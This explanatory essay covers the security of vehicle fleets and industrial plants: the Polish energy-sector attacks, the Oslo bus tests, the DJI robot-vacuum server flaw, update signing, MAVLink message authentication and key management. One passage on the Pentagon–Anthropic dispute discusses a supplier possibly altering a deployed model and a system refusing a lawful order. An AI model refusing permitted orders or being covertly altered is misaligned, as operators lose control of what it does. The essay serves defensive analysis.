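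According to SecurityWeek, Hitachi blamed poor security around its products and told customers that the affected devices had default passwords, outdated firmware and recommended protections switched off. These problems appear to have been real, and the farms could have fixed them. But an optional check depends on every customer noticing it, and here every customer who had the option left it off. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* recommends prioritizing updates that allow firmware checks and, where such checks are not yet possible, planning for devices to stop working altogether.

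#### Where the passwords were different

Some farms had a local computer that showed staff the state of the substation. The intruders logged in and destroyed the files on computers that still had the password set at installation, but where there was a different password, they tried to guess it, failed, and left the computer undamaged. Few attacks allow such a direct comparison, because here the same intruders targeted the same kind of machine in the same campaign.

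The comparison is limited because CERT Polska does not give the number of computers in each group, and a farm that changed its passwords may have been more careful in other ways. Still, the failed guesses are good evidence that the password made the difference, though it might not have stopped a more patient attacker. At the substations, the attack seems to have been partly automated, working through the devices on each network in order and skipping the rest after a failure. One well-protected device may therefore have spared the devices after it, but only because of how the intruders had written their tools.

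#### Who was responsible

The grid company could tell at once that it had lost contact with the farms, but finding out who was responsible took far longer than an owner can wait to restore control. The security companies Dragos and ESET at first linked the attack to groups associated with Russian military intelligence, while CERT Polska connected it to a different set of hackers. In July 2026 the UK and the EU blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. The EU's statement, *Cyber / Russia*, specifically mentions sabotage of Polish heat and power plants.

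### The second heat plant

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed another attack from the same morning, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Around 7 a.m., several controllers stopped, and a steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped with them. According to the plant's staff, the intruders had also set passwords on the controllers that prevented anyone from restarting or reprogramming them.

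The wind farms had only lost control, but here the intruders' commands took effect instead of the owner's. This was a narrow form of hostile control, since the intruders seem to have used it only to stop machines, not to run them as they chose. Staff reset the controllers, reloaded the control programs from backups and restored operation before any customer lost heating.

Maintenance was under way at the time, so the plant assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. It reported the event only for information. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and investigated anyway, which took more than three months. The intruders were active that day from about 5.30 until 10.10, and staff began repairs at about 7.30. For more than two and a half hours, the owner and the intruders both had access to the plant's systems, so a controller obeying its owner during that time did not prove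 that the intruders had gone.

The attackers got into the heat plant through a wind farm. The grid company ran a private mobile network to reach its remote sites, and the network's settings let any device on it contact any other. One controller at the heat plant was on this network and still had its default password. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that the farm and the plant had no other connection. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route but found that such settings were common in Poland. Drones and vehicles can also use private mobile networks. If the invented fleet's network had the same settings, someone who captured one vehicle might be able to contact the other 1,023. CERT Polska recommends blocking contact between devices and treating a private network that an organisation cannot inspect as no safer than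 the internet.

The plant's own equipment held little evidence of this. The intruders had wrecked the controller they entered through, and the staff had erased the logs on the other controllers by resetting them. Investigators reconstructed the attack from records of network traffic, the mobile company's logs and a router at the wind farm. The intruders had reset that router too, but its older software happened to keep a log of events. The staff were right to get the heating plant running quickly, but doing so destroyed evidence of how they had lost control. An owner can avoid having to choose between a quick recovery and preserving evidence by keeping copies of the logs where neither intruders nor staff making hurried repairs can erase them.

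### Do fixed plants tell us much about moving vehicles?

The recovery times in these cases are poor guides for a fleet, and are probably too optimistic. The Ukrainian companies recovered within six hours by having engineers drive to the substations. A fleet's owner may not know where its vehicles are, and cannot reset one in flight. Even with every vehicle back at base, ten technicians would take about 51 hours to restore all 1,024 if each vehicle took one technician half an hour. Stopping is also safer for most plants than for a drone in the air.

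Silence is also harder to interpret in a fleet. A substation is supposed to be in constant contact, so a lost connection needs an explanation. In the invented fleet, about ten vehicles are usually silent, give or take about three by chance. If an intruder cut off 30 more, the jump to about 40 would be obvious, but a loss of three would look like normal variation. Hills, weather and jamming tend to silence vehicles in groups, so in practice even a larger attack might pass for bad reception.

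Patchy contact gives vehicles some protection, because an intruder cannot send anything to a machine that is out of range. But it may only delay the harm, since each vehicle can download a corrupted update from a server when it reconnects.

The age of the equipment is a stronger reason to doubt the comparison. Langner says that plant owners take around ten years to adopt new control technology, and many devices at the Polish farms were running old firmware. A fleet designed today can require a second factor and signed updates from the start, which would avoid some of the simplest mistakes. But a fleet of identical vehicles has a disadvantage, because an attacker who has studied one has learned most of what there is to know about the rest. The industrial targets were less uniform. The Polish farms used controllers from at least two manufacturers, and some of their computers survived because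 somebody had chosen a different password. The early version of Stuxnet depended so closely on the layout of one plant that, in Langner's view, a small change there could have made it useless.

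## How much control do manufacturers and suppliers keep?

The intruders at the Polish wind farms had to break in before they could install corrupted firmware. A manufacturer usually doesn't have to, because it designs its machines to accept its own software. It may also keep remote access for diagnostics after the sale, to read fault codes and battery data and sometimes change a setting to clear a fault. Many machines also depend on the manufacturer's cloud service. When an owner taps a button in an app, the command goes to the manufacturer's server, and the machine acts on the commands it receives from that server.

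An owner can easily miss this access because none of it passes through the control station. A machine may have its own SIM card, which lets it exchange data with the manufacturer without using the owner's network. The agency in the example could log every order from its three stations and still have no record that the manufacturer had changed a setting on 200 vehicles.

### The Oslo bus test

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, tested this kind of access in the summer of 2025. It has more than 100 buses from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. According to EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025), Ruter took a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL to an isolated site inside a mountain. Ruter wanted to know whether anyone could use the cameras for surveillance and whether a supplier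 could interfere with the vehicles.

The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures out. The VDL bus could not receive software updates remotely, but the Yutong bus could. Yutong could also use a Romanian SIM card to access the system that manages the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. Nobody could drive the Yutong bus remotely, according to Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025).

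That headline overstates Ruter's finding. Ruter found a connection to the power system and inferred that a shutdown was possible. It did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus or planned to, and Movia, a Danish transport company, said that authorities there had not reported any such case. A manufacturer that only wanted to service batteries might install the same connection, so the connection is not evidence of an intent to stop buses.

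Owners still have reason to worry about access that nobody has misused. A government might order the manufacturer to use it, or an intruder might take it over. Experts found weaknesses in a Chinese software update platform that lists Yutong as a customer, though the provider has since fixed them.

Britain's Department for Transport began looking into the matter with the National Cyber Security Centre. heise online's *Investigation* reports about 700 Yutong buses in Britain and 850 in Norway. Movia reviewed its own risks and said the Norwegian findings showed that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of a bus. This is consistent with Ruter's conclusion if "take control" means driving the bus rather than just stopping it.

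Movia also passed on the Norwegian advisers' view that the problem affects all vehicles with such electronics, not just Chinese ones. Ruter's comparison can't settle this, since it covered one bus of each make and the Dutch bus may have lacked remote updates only because it was older.

Yutong says that encryption and access controls protect the connection, and that it needs the customer's authorisation to use the connection. How much this protects the customer depends on which system checks the authorisation. If Yutong's server does, the customer relies on Yutong to block its own unauthorised access. The customer would have more control if the bus refused any change that lacked a code made with the customer's key.

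The bus's simple design helped Ruter, because its systems have little connection to one another and its critical functions have only one link to the outside world. Ruter can therefore cut that link, or hold back updates to examine them before they reach the bus. EMTA compares today's buses to a car from 2016 and warns that the risk will grow as buses gain driver assistance and autonomy. The owner of an autonomous fleet may not be able to cut the link so easily, because it could carry maps, orders and telemetry as well as updates.

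### One owner's credential and 7,000 robots

The drone maker DJI also sells a robot vacuum cleaner called the Romo. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, then wrote a program that connected to them using a token, a digital credential meant to prove that he owned that robot. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that the servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 robots in 24 countries. He could watch live video from strangers' homes, switch on microphones and produce floor plans. DroneXL (2026) also describes him driving other people's vacuums.

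The robots send their messages to a central server, which passes them on to subscribers. The server authenticated subscribers by checking that each had a valid token, and Azdoufal, a real customer, had a genuine one. But it had no authorisation rule restricting subscribers to messages from their own machines. DJI pointed out that encryption had always been in place, but encryption only protected the messages on their way to and from the server, and the server itself was sending them to Azdoufal.

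Suppose each of the 1,024 vehicles in the invented fleet has its own credential, which should give access to that vehicle alone. Only 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible pairings of credential and vehicle are then legitimate. A server that authenticates credentials without checking which vehicle each one is authorised for accepts all of the pairings, so one stolen credential gives access to every vehicle.

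DJI said it had found the fault itself in late January, and it released patches on 8 and 10 February. Customers did not have to do anything, which is an advantage of a cloud service. But shortly after DJI told a journalist that it had fixed the problem, Azdoufal showed that thousands of robots, including the journalist's own, were still reporting to him. The first patch had not reached all of DJI's servers, and at least one other flaw was still open on 17 February. According to TechSpot, DJI also said that very few people had exploited the fault and that nearly all of them were security researchers. Robot owners can't easily check this, because the evidence is in DJI's server records.

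DJI has often answered doubts about its drones with independent audits. In May 2026 it published another, in which the security company OnDefend spent five months examining two drone models. Security Point Break (2026) reports that OnDefend found no hidden backdoors and no problems of medium risk or higher. The audit covered firmware, apps, controllers, radio emissions, hardware and network traffic. This is useful evidence about those two models, but an audit of devices would probably miss a fault like the Romo's, which lay in the permissions on DJI's servers. DJI could also change the firmware or the servers after the audit.

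### An attacker in the supplier's place

CubePilot, an Australian company, makes autopilots for drones, boats, submarines and ground vehicles. Its customers include Ukraine, according to Cyber Daily's *Aussie unmanned systems firm CubePilot boss warns of ‘security incident’* (2026). On 24 July 2026, an attacker gained control of the settings that direct internet traffic for one of its domain names. People who visited CubePilot's services that day may have reached the attacker's servers instead and typed their passwords there.

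Antipov (2026) explains in *Дронам едва не промыли мозги. Хакеры захватили инфраструктуру CubePilot* that the attacker also obtained valid certificates for every address under the domain, so browsers showed an ordinary secure connection. A typical web certificate shows that its holder controls a domain name, and the attacker controlled this one for part of that day. The certificates were therefore accurate, but they were not evidence that a visitor had reached CubePilot.

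CubePilot recovered the domain the same day and had the certificates revoked. It told customers not to install firmware downloaded on 24 or 25 July until the company had checked the files, according to SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* (2026). It considered earlier downloads safe. The warning probably included 25 July because many computers store internet addresses for a while and may have kept contacting the attacker's servers after CubePilot recovered the domain.

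By 31 July the company had not confirmed any tampering with firmware or drones, but it had not finished checking and does not appear to have published a result since. The public evidence shows that the attacker could have offered false firmware, but not whether anyone received it.

A compromised distribution server can disrupt a fleet even if the firmware is sound. Russian developers produce firmware called "1001" that adapts consumer drones for use in the war in Ukraine. Hackers broke into the servers that deliver it, displayed false messages on operators' terminals and disabled the system, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. The developers said the firmware was intact but advised operators to disconnect their terminals.

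### Checking where an update came from

Signed updates are the usual protection against a false download site. As long as the manufacturer keeps its private key off its website, an attacker who controls only the website can't make a vehicle accept a false file.

A published hash is weaker, because an attacker who alters the firmware may be able to replace the hash too. Vulners' *CVE-2026-32294 JetKVM insufficient firmware verification* describes this fault in a JetKVM device, which could have accepted altered firmware from a compromised update server.

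The security company Aviatrix reports a similar problem in a device from the satellite equipment maker CubeSpace. The device used a checksum that could show whether a file was damaged but not who had made it, so someone with physical access could install malicious firmware. A newer version can check signatures at start-up, but customers have to switch it on. At the Polish wind farms, nobody who had a similar option had switched it on.

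A signature doesn't help if an attacker is inside the supplier's process for producing software. In 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had altered the system that SolarWinds, an American software company, used to turn its source code into finished programs. SolarWinds then signed the altered updates, and as many as 18,000 customers received them. A thief who steals the signing key can also send out signed malicious updates, without access to that system. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) describes another case, in which an attacker took over the update system of cPGuard, a security program for web servers, and sent a malicious update to nearly 3,000 machines.

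Reproducible builds are designed to catch changes like those at SolarWinds. The supplier sets up its build tools so that anyone who compiles the same source code gets the same program, bit for bit. An independent laboratory can then build the program itself and compare its hash with the supplier's. The hashes will differ if someone has inserted code during the supplier's build. But a match only shows that the program came from that source code. People still have to read the code, preferably with a second person approving each change, and the supplier has to let the laboratory see it. The method also works poorly for learned models, because repeating the training rarely produces an identical model and nobody can read a model as they would source code.

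A public log of releases guards against a different danger, that a supplier sends one customer a special version while everyone else gets the normal one. The supplier enters the hash of every release in a tamper-evident log, and vehicles refuse any release that is missing from it. To get a special version accepted, the supplier would have to publish its hash, and auditors could notice that no other customer had received that release. Google keeps such a log for the system software on its Pixel phones. Such a log doesn't show that a release is harmless, and it helps only if somebody checks it.

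### Giving the owner a veto

An approval rule gives the owner a say in what the vehicles install, which none of these checks does. Under this rule, a vehicle installs software only if both the owner and the manufacturer have signed it. In the invented fleet, the manufacturer could still write any software it liked, but neither it nor the agency could install software on any of the 1,024 vehicles without the other's signature.

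Such a rule has two weaknesses. The manufacturer usually writes the program that checks the signatures, so the owner has to trust that program or have someone inspect it. Approval can also become automatic. If an agency signs all releases within minutes because its staff cannot assess them, it gains little more than a record of what it installed.

An owner who doesn't trust the manufacturer's software can still disconnect a vehicle by removing its SIM card or switching off a gateway that carries all the traffic. This suited the Oslo buses because each had a driver and didn't need the connection to run. A drone that depends on a cloud service for its orders would stop being useful, and one with a second, undocumented radio would still be connected. Disconnecting a vehicle also cuts off diagnostics that might have warned of a failing battery.

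### How long should an owner wait?

Delaying an update gives other people time to discover that it is bad. CubePilot's advice about firmware was public by 29 July, five days after the attack. Customers who downloaded a file on 24 July and waited a week to install it would have had time to see the advice, but those who waited a day might not have.

Waiting also protects against honest mistakes. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The agency with the invented fleet could install each update on 16 vehicles, wait two days, install it on 128 more, and wait again before updating the remaining 880. An update that disabled vehicles immediately would then disable only 16 vehicles instead of all 1,024. But a trial of a few days would not detect malicious code set to activate at a later date.

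The argument for installing updates quickly is that waiting leaves known flaws open. By mid-November 2026, over 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded that year, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The danger also grows when a patch comes out, because attackers can compare the old and new software to find the flaw and may exploit it before owners update.

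The total exaggerates the urgency for any one fleet, because its vehicles contain only a small part of the world's software. The security firm VulnCheck also found that attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, or roughly 1,400 in every 100,000. An owner could therefore wait a week before installing most updates, and quickly install those that fix a flaw that attackers already use or that outsiders can easily reach. The owner should not rely on the supplier alone to judge urgency, because an attacker who controlled the supplier's systems would mark a malicious update as urgent.

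Ruter can see that an update is coming and hold it, but its ability to inspect the update during the wait is limited. An update is usually compiled machine code, which its maker may encrypt, and specialists can take much longer than a week to find a hidden function in one. Limiting what outsiders can reach is often more practical, because a flaw is less urgent in a service that nobody can contact.

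### AI models in military service

Armed forces that use commercial AI models face the same choice between accepting a supplier's updates and falling behind. Much of the public evidence comes from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American maker of the language model Claude. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", and the company refused. In March the Pentagon declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered staff to remove it within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

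The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might interfere with military operations the company disliked. An official's memorandum cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights" (weights are the stored numbers that determine how a model behaves). It also cited an executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. A government lawyer told a court that the company might "manipulate the software" so that it did not work as the military expected, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

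Anthropic said that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company cannot see how it is used, control it or shut it down, and that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). A company's assurance about its own access is normally weak evidence, but here the government conceded the point. A federal court in California wrote in August that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access", according to SiliconANGLE. These statements concern models running in national security systems. A supplier that runs a model for a customer on its own computers can change it or switch it off.

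The California court set aside one of the Pentagon's two designations. According to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), the judge found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". But in September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different law with a broader definition of risk. The appeals court reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

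The two courts' findings about access are compatible. The supplier can't access the copy the Pentagon is running, but it decides what the next version will be like. The Pentagon can refuse that version and keep the old one, which nobody outside can alter, but the old one will fall behind newer models. It can also test each new version, though tests cover only the situations the testers think of.

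Opinions differ on whether openly stated limits should count as a security risk. The appeals court held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. The industry association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. Thayer sides with the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), arguing that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty caused by a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses.

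The dissent distinguishes restrictions stated in the contract from hidden ones. A fleet owner can plan around a stated restriction or choose another supplier before depending on the product, which is impossible if the restriction is hidden. But a commander whose system unexpectedly refuses a lawful order has lost some control whether or not the contract mentioned the restriction.

Changing suppliers is slow. People familiar with the Pentagon's systems told Defense One (2026) that operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed into the models, reconsider how they share data with intelligence agencies and test whether the replacements worked as the military expected. The removal order allowed up to 180 days for this, so the Pentagon could have kept using Claude until early September, six months after declaring it a risk.

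## How does a vehicle check that an order is genuine, and who holds the keys?

An owner that has decided whose software its vehicles will run must still make them ignore orders from strangers. Many drones exchange orders and telemetry in an open format called MAVLink. The Dronecode Foundation's *Drone Industry Rallies Behind MAVLink-Military* (2026) reports that more than a million vehicles have used it. The current version, MAVLink 2, includes a public scheme for authenticating messages, so anyone can see each check that an order must pass.

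### One order, step by step

Suppose one of the invented fleet's three control stations orders vehicle 417 to return to base. The station and the vehicle hold the same secret key, which is 32 bytes of binary data. Under the scheme in MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the station first writes the order as an ordinary message, with a header, the content and a checksum that catches transmission errors. It adds a one-byte number for the radio or network link and a six-byte timestamp, which counts units of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015. It then computes a short code:

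code = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + content + checksum + link number + timestamp)

The plus signs mean the station joins the parts end to end. SHA-256 is a standard hash function that produces a 256-bit result, and the station sends only the first 48 bits. The key stays at the station. The link number, timestamp and code add a total of 13 bytes to the message.

Vehicle 417 repeats the computation with its own copy of the key and discards the order if the result doesn't match. An altered order fails this test. An outsider without the key can only guess the code, with a 1 in 281 trillion chance each time. At a thousand guesses a second, guessing correctly would take about 8,900 years on average. The full hash would be even harder to guess, but it would add 26 bytes to every message.

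The timestamp protects against replay, in which someone records a genuine order and sends it again later. The vehicle discards any message that is older than the last one from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the vehicle's own clock. If someone recorded the return order at noon and rebroadcast it at 12.05, the code would still be correct, but the vehicle would reject the message as too old. The vehicle tracks the latest timestamp separately for each link, so that it doesn't reject a message sent over a slow radio because a later one arrived first over Wi-Fi.

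A vehicle needs to keep reliable time for this. Some vehicles have no clock that runs when the power is off, so MAVLink's guidance is to save the timestamp at least once a minute. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot program, saves it when someone installs a key and when the drone shuts down properly. But according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, most people turn a drone off by pulling out the battery. The saved time after a restart is therefore usually the time the key was installed.

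### What the code leaves open

Like a digital signature, the code hides nothing, so keeping orders and telemetry secret takes an encrypted radio link as well.

The code also does not identify the sender. MAVLink calls it a signature, but it is a shared-key message code. The PX4 project acknowledges that the method shows only that a message came from some device with the key. If the whole invented fleet used one key, any of its 1,027 stations and vehicles could send an order in the name of any other, and the agency could not prove which station had sent it, let alone which person was sitting there.

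The scheme also has no rule about who may give which orders. A computer that holds the key only to read battery levels could also order a landing. In the terms of Lampson and colleagues, the scheme partly shows who said something, but not whether the vehicle should trust them to say it.

Some messages are not checked. PX4 accepts unsigned "heartbeats", the regular messages systems send to announce their presence, because some equipment cannot sign them, so an outsider can fake a heartbeat but not an order. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, exempts anything connected by USB cable, according to ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing*, which lets an owner erase a key that no longer works. PX4 checks messages sent over USB too, so an owner who has lost the key must remove the drone's memory card or reload its firmware. With either program, someone with physical access to the vehicle can bypass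 the check.

### Off unless someone turns it on

Signing only helps if someone has enabled it. MAVLink doesn't require authentication by default, according to CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), a warning about PX4 that the American cybersecurity agency issued on 31 March. With signing off, anyone who has access to a drone's MAVLink interface can send it any message, including ones that give direct access to its onboard computer. NVD's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, rates the problem's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

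That score reflects how much an attacker could do and how easily, not how many drones are exposed. The attacker first has to reach the command interface, for example by being within range of an unprotected radio or on the drone's network. An encrypted radio link or a private network can prevent this even if signing is off. CISA knew of no public exploitation when it published the warning.

PX4's developers left signing off on purpose, to make development and testing easier. Their guide, *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, makes the company that builds the finished drone responsible for securing its links. The advisory therefore describes a documented choice more than a programming mistake. But optional protections often stay off, as Hitachi's did at the Polish wind farms, and a fleet owner who buys finished drones may never see PX4's guide. According to the guide, nobody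 has audited PX4's implementation of signing, although the protocol was audited as a draft.

In *Performance Analysis of Signing Algorithms and Integrity Enhancement Techniques for MAVLink*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues describe a simulated attack in which they connected a legitimate and a malicious copy of QGroundControl, a popular control station program, to the same drone. Without signing, the drone obeyed both copies. Once the researchers enabled signing, it ignored every control command from the malicious copy.

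The result is expected from the design, and it applies only to an intruder who doesn't have the key. The drone and the legitimate station had also agreed on their key over an open channel, a step that needs a separate check of who is at the other end.

Lee and colleagues say many drone makers leave signing out because of the computing time it needs, but their own measurements suggest it needs very little. Signing added 1.2 to 1.5 microseconds per message. True digital signatures took longer to check, from 26.7 microseconds for the Ed25519 method to 187.5 for the older ECDSA. At 100 messages a second, even ECDSA would use less than 2 per cent of the computer's time. The team recommends digital signatures for critical messages and shared-key codes for the rest. However, they worked with simulation software, and a drone's small onboard computer could well be slower.

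MAVLink's military users may eventually get stronger checks. In May 2026 Lorenz Meier, who created MAVLink, published a first draft of an extension called MAVLink-Military. The Dronecode Foundation's *MAVLink-M Work Group Announcement* (2026) lists "stronger assurances around authorization and identity" among its aims but leaves the final form to a working group. The early scope also covers targeting, arming payloads and controlling them remotely, according to the Dronecode Foundation's *Kicking Off the New MAVLink Military Working Group in Washington D.C*.

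By the end of July, engineers from 14 companies had built seven working integrations of the draft, mostly to show that one company's payloads would work on another's aircraft. The Dronecode Foundation's account of the event does not mention signing or keys. Existing MAVLink equipment will work unchanged under the extension, which makes adoption easier but presumably also means that unsigned messages will remain possible.

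### The life of a key

MAVLink lets a station generate a key at random or derive it from a typed phrase. A random 32-byte key has about 10^77 possible values, but a word of eight lower-case letters has only about 209 billion, few enough for a computer to search. Hashing the word into a 32-byte key does not increase that number. MAVLink's documentation also recommends removing the authentication codes from telemetry logs so that outsiders cannot use them in such a search.

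Loading the first key is risky because the vehicle has no earlier key to check it against. PX4 accepts a first key from anyone who can reach the vehicle, so a stranger who loaded one before the owner did would lock the owner out. Owners following the PX4 guide load the key over a cable or another trusted link before they use the vehicle anywhere else. At five minutes per vehicle, this would take about 85 hours for the invented fleet. The manufacturer could load the keys in the factory, but its staff might then be able to copy them. Giving every vehicle the same default key would repeat the mistake of the default passwords in Poland.

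PX4 stores the key in a file on a removable memory card, where anyone who has the card can read it. Storing the key in protected hardware is safer. A secure element is a small chip that computes codes or signatures on request but has no function for outputting the key. Control stations can use a larger device of the same kind, called a hardware security module.

Such hardware prevents an intruder from copying a key but not from using it. Someone who takes over a station's computer can have the chip sign false orders until the owner recovers the station. A stolen copy of the key would be much worse, because it would work from anywhere until the vehicles stopped accepting it.

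Replacing keys regularly, known as rotation, limits how long an undetected copy stays useful. PX4 can't do this automatically, so someone has to send each vehicle a new key in a message authenticated with the old one. The vehicle rejects the change while its motors are armed, so nobody can switch keys in flight. MAVLink's guidance is to send keys only over a secure link such as a cable, which in practice means recalling the vehicles. If the vehicles are never all at base at once, the fleet also needs a period in which both the old and new keys work. The protocol would allow this, but MAVLink's standard C and Python libraries hold only one key per link.

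A shared key makes it awkward to hand a vehicle from one control station to another, because the first station still has its copy and can command the vehicle until someone changes the key. An older MAVLink handover message relies on a password of up to 25 characters, which a station may send unencrypted.

A newer method allows one primary station and several secondary ones. *Multi GCS update* (Davidsastresas, 2026) proposed adding it to QGroundControl. Only the primary station can steer the vehicle manually, and another station must go through a takeover procedure to replace it. This should stop two pilots from trying to steer the same vehicle at once. It doesn't protect against misuse of a station, since secondary stations can still send commands and whole missions.

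When an owner revokes a shared key, every remaining holder needs a new one. Digital signatures make this easier, because the agency can tell the vehicles to stop accepting one station's public key without changing the other two stations' keys. With either method, a vehicle that is out of contact will keep accepting the old key until it receives the revocation, unless its permissions expire first.

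A captured vehicle should ideally erase its keys before anyone can extract them. The US standard for cryptographic hardware, FIPS 140-3, requires devices at its higher levels to erase their keys when someone opens the case. A vehicle could also erase its keys after a long time without contact, but then a drone that had only lost its signal behind a mountain could no longer verify its owner's orders.

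The designer also has to decide how a vehicle behaves without a key. If PX4 finds no key at startup, it treats signing as switched off and accepts all messages. That suits an owner who has lost a key and wants to regain control of the drone. In a design that erases keys for protection, the vehicle should instead refuse all orders until the owner has physically reloaded a key.

### One key for the fleet or one for each vehicle

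The agency could give all 1,024 vehicles the same key, give each vehicle its own key, or have its stations sign orders with a private key that no vehicle holds. The table is simplified by assuming that the three stations share whatever secrets they need.

| | One fleet key | One key per vehicle | Digital signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret keys the stations must guard | 1 | 1,024 | 1 |
| Messages needed to give the whole fleet one order | 1 | 1,024 | 1 |
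| Other vehicles at risk if someone extracts the keys from one | 1,023 | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicles at risk if someone steals the stations' keys | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

A single key shared by the whole fleet is simple to manage, but capturing one vehicle can expose it, and in a war that may happen every day. Giving each vehicle its own key limits the damage to the captured vehicle, but the stations must then address each vehicle individually. The stations can compute each key from a master key and the vehicle's serial number instead of storing 1,024 keys, though a thief who obtained the master key could do the same. Digital signatures let the stations send one order to the whole fleet without a captured vehicle exposing the others, but they require longer messages and more computing. None of these methods protects the fleet if an attacker gets the stations' keys.

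Manufacturers still give many machines the same secret. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-78251* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that 16 models of DJI drone share the same built-in credentials for a file service. Someone connected to a drone's internal network or USB port could use them to fill its storage, which would stop it recording its flights and might block firmware updates. The credentials do not give anyone control of the flight. But anyone who learns them from one drone knows them for the others, and owners have to wait for DJI to fix the problem with new firmware.

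### Removing one vehicle from 1,024

A fleet that authenticates its orders with digital signatures may still want a shared key to encrypt messages that every vehicle should be able to read. If someone captures vehicle 417, the agency has to give the other 1,023 a new shared key without letting 417 learn it. Encrypting the new key separately for each vehicle takes 1,023 messages. *Key Management for Multicast* (1999), by Wallner, Harder and Agee of the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes a method that takes far fewer messages.

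Their method arranges the keys in a tree. The agency puts the vehicles into 512 pairs, the pairs into 256 groups of four, and so on up to a single group of 1,024. Each group has its own key, and the key of the largest group is the fleet's shared key. Each vehicle stores its own key and the keys of the ten groups it belongs to, 11 in total.

When the agency removes vehicle 417, it has to replace the keys of all ten groups the vehicle belonged to, starting with the smallest. It sends the pair's new key only to 417's former partner, encrypted with the partner's own key. It sends the new key for the group of four in two messages, one encrypted with the pair's new key and the other with the neighbouring pair's key, which 417 never had. Each of the eight larger groups also needs two messages, one for the half that contained 417 and one for the other half. The total is 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 messages.

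Removing a member from a tree with k branches at each point and d levels takes at most kd − 1 messages, which is 2 × 10 − 1 = 19 here. The agency can cut this to ten by packing several keys into each message and sending one message to each of ten groups that 417 did not belong to. These groups have 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 vehicles, and together they contain all 1,023 remaining vehicles. At a tenth of a second per message, sending 19 messages would take about two seconds, and sending 1,023 would take about 102 seconds.

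Wallner and colleagues also considered a scheme that needs only one message. Each vehicle stores a secret number for every other vehicle but not its own. To remove 417, the agency announces that 417 is being removed, and all the others combine 417's secret with the old key to make the new one. But each vehicle must store 1,023 secrets, and two removed vehicles could get back in by sharing theirs. The tree prevents this, because removed vehicles that pool their keys can read only what at least one of them could already read alone.

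The tree reduces the number of messages, but all 1,023 vehicles still have to receive the ones meant for them. The ten or so vehicles that are usually out of contact will miss the change and need it later. A vehicle that receives messages in the wrong order also has to store them, because it needs each new key to decrypt the next. The server that runs the tree holds 2,047 keys, and an intruder there gets all of them.

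Later protocols use the same idea. Rochford, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) tested one of them, Messaging Layer Security, for groups of autonomous drones that communicate over poor connections. They also tested signatures that several key holders make together.

### What a thief can do with a signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China used a signing key that belonged to Microsoft to break into the email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing. The fullest public account is an official US inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

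When people log in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues them a digitally signed token, and the mail servers admit anyone whose token has a valid signature. The group signed its own tokens with the stolen key, so it did not need anyone's password. The mail servers worked as Microsoft had built them.

The key should have been useless by then. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But the company replaced keys of this type by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process led to a major outage. Its staff got no alert that an old key was still active. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the mail service's checks let it open business and government accounts too. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the key and the flaw together gave access to essentially any account on the service, anywhere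 in the world.

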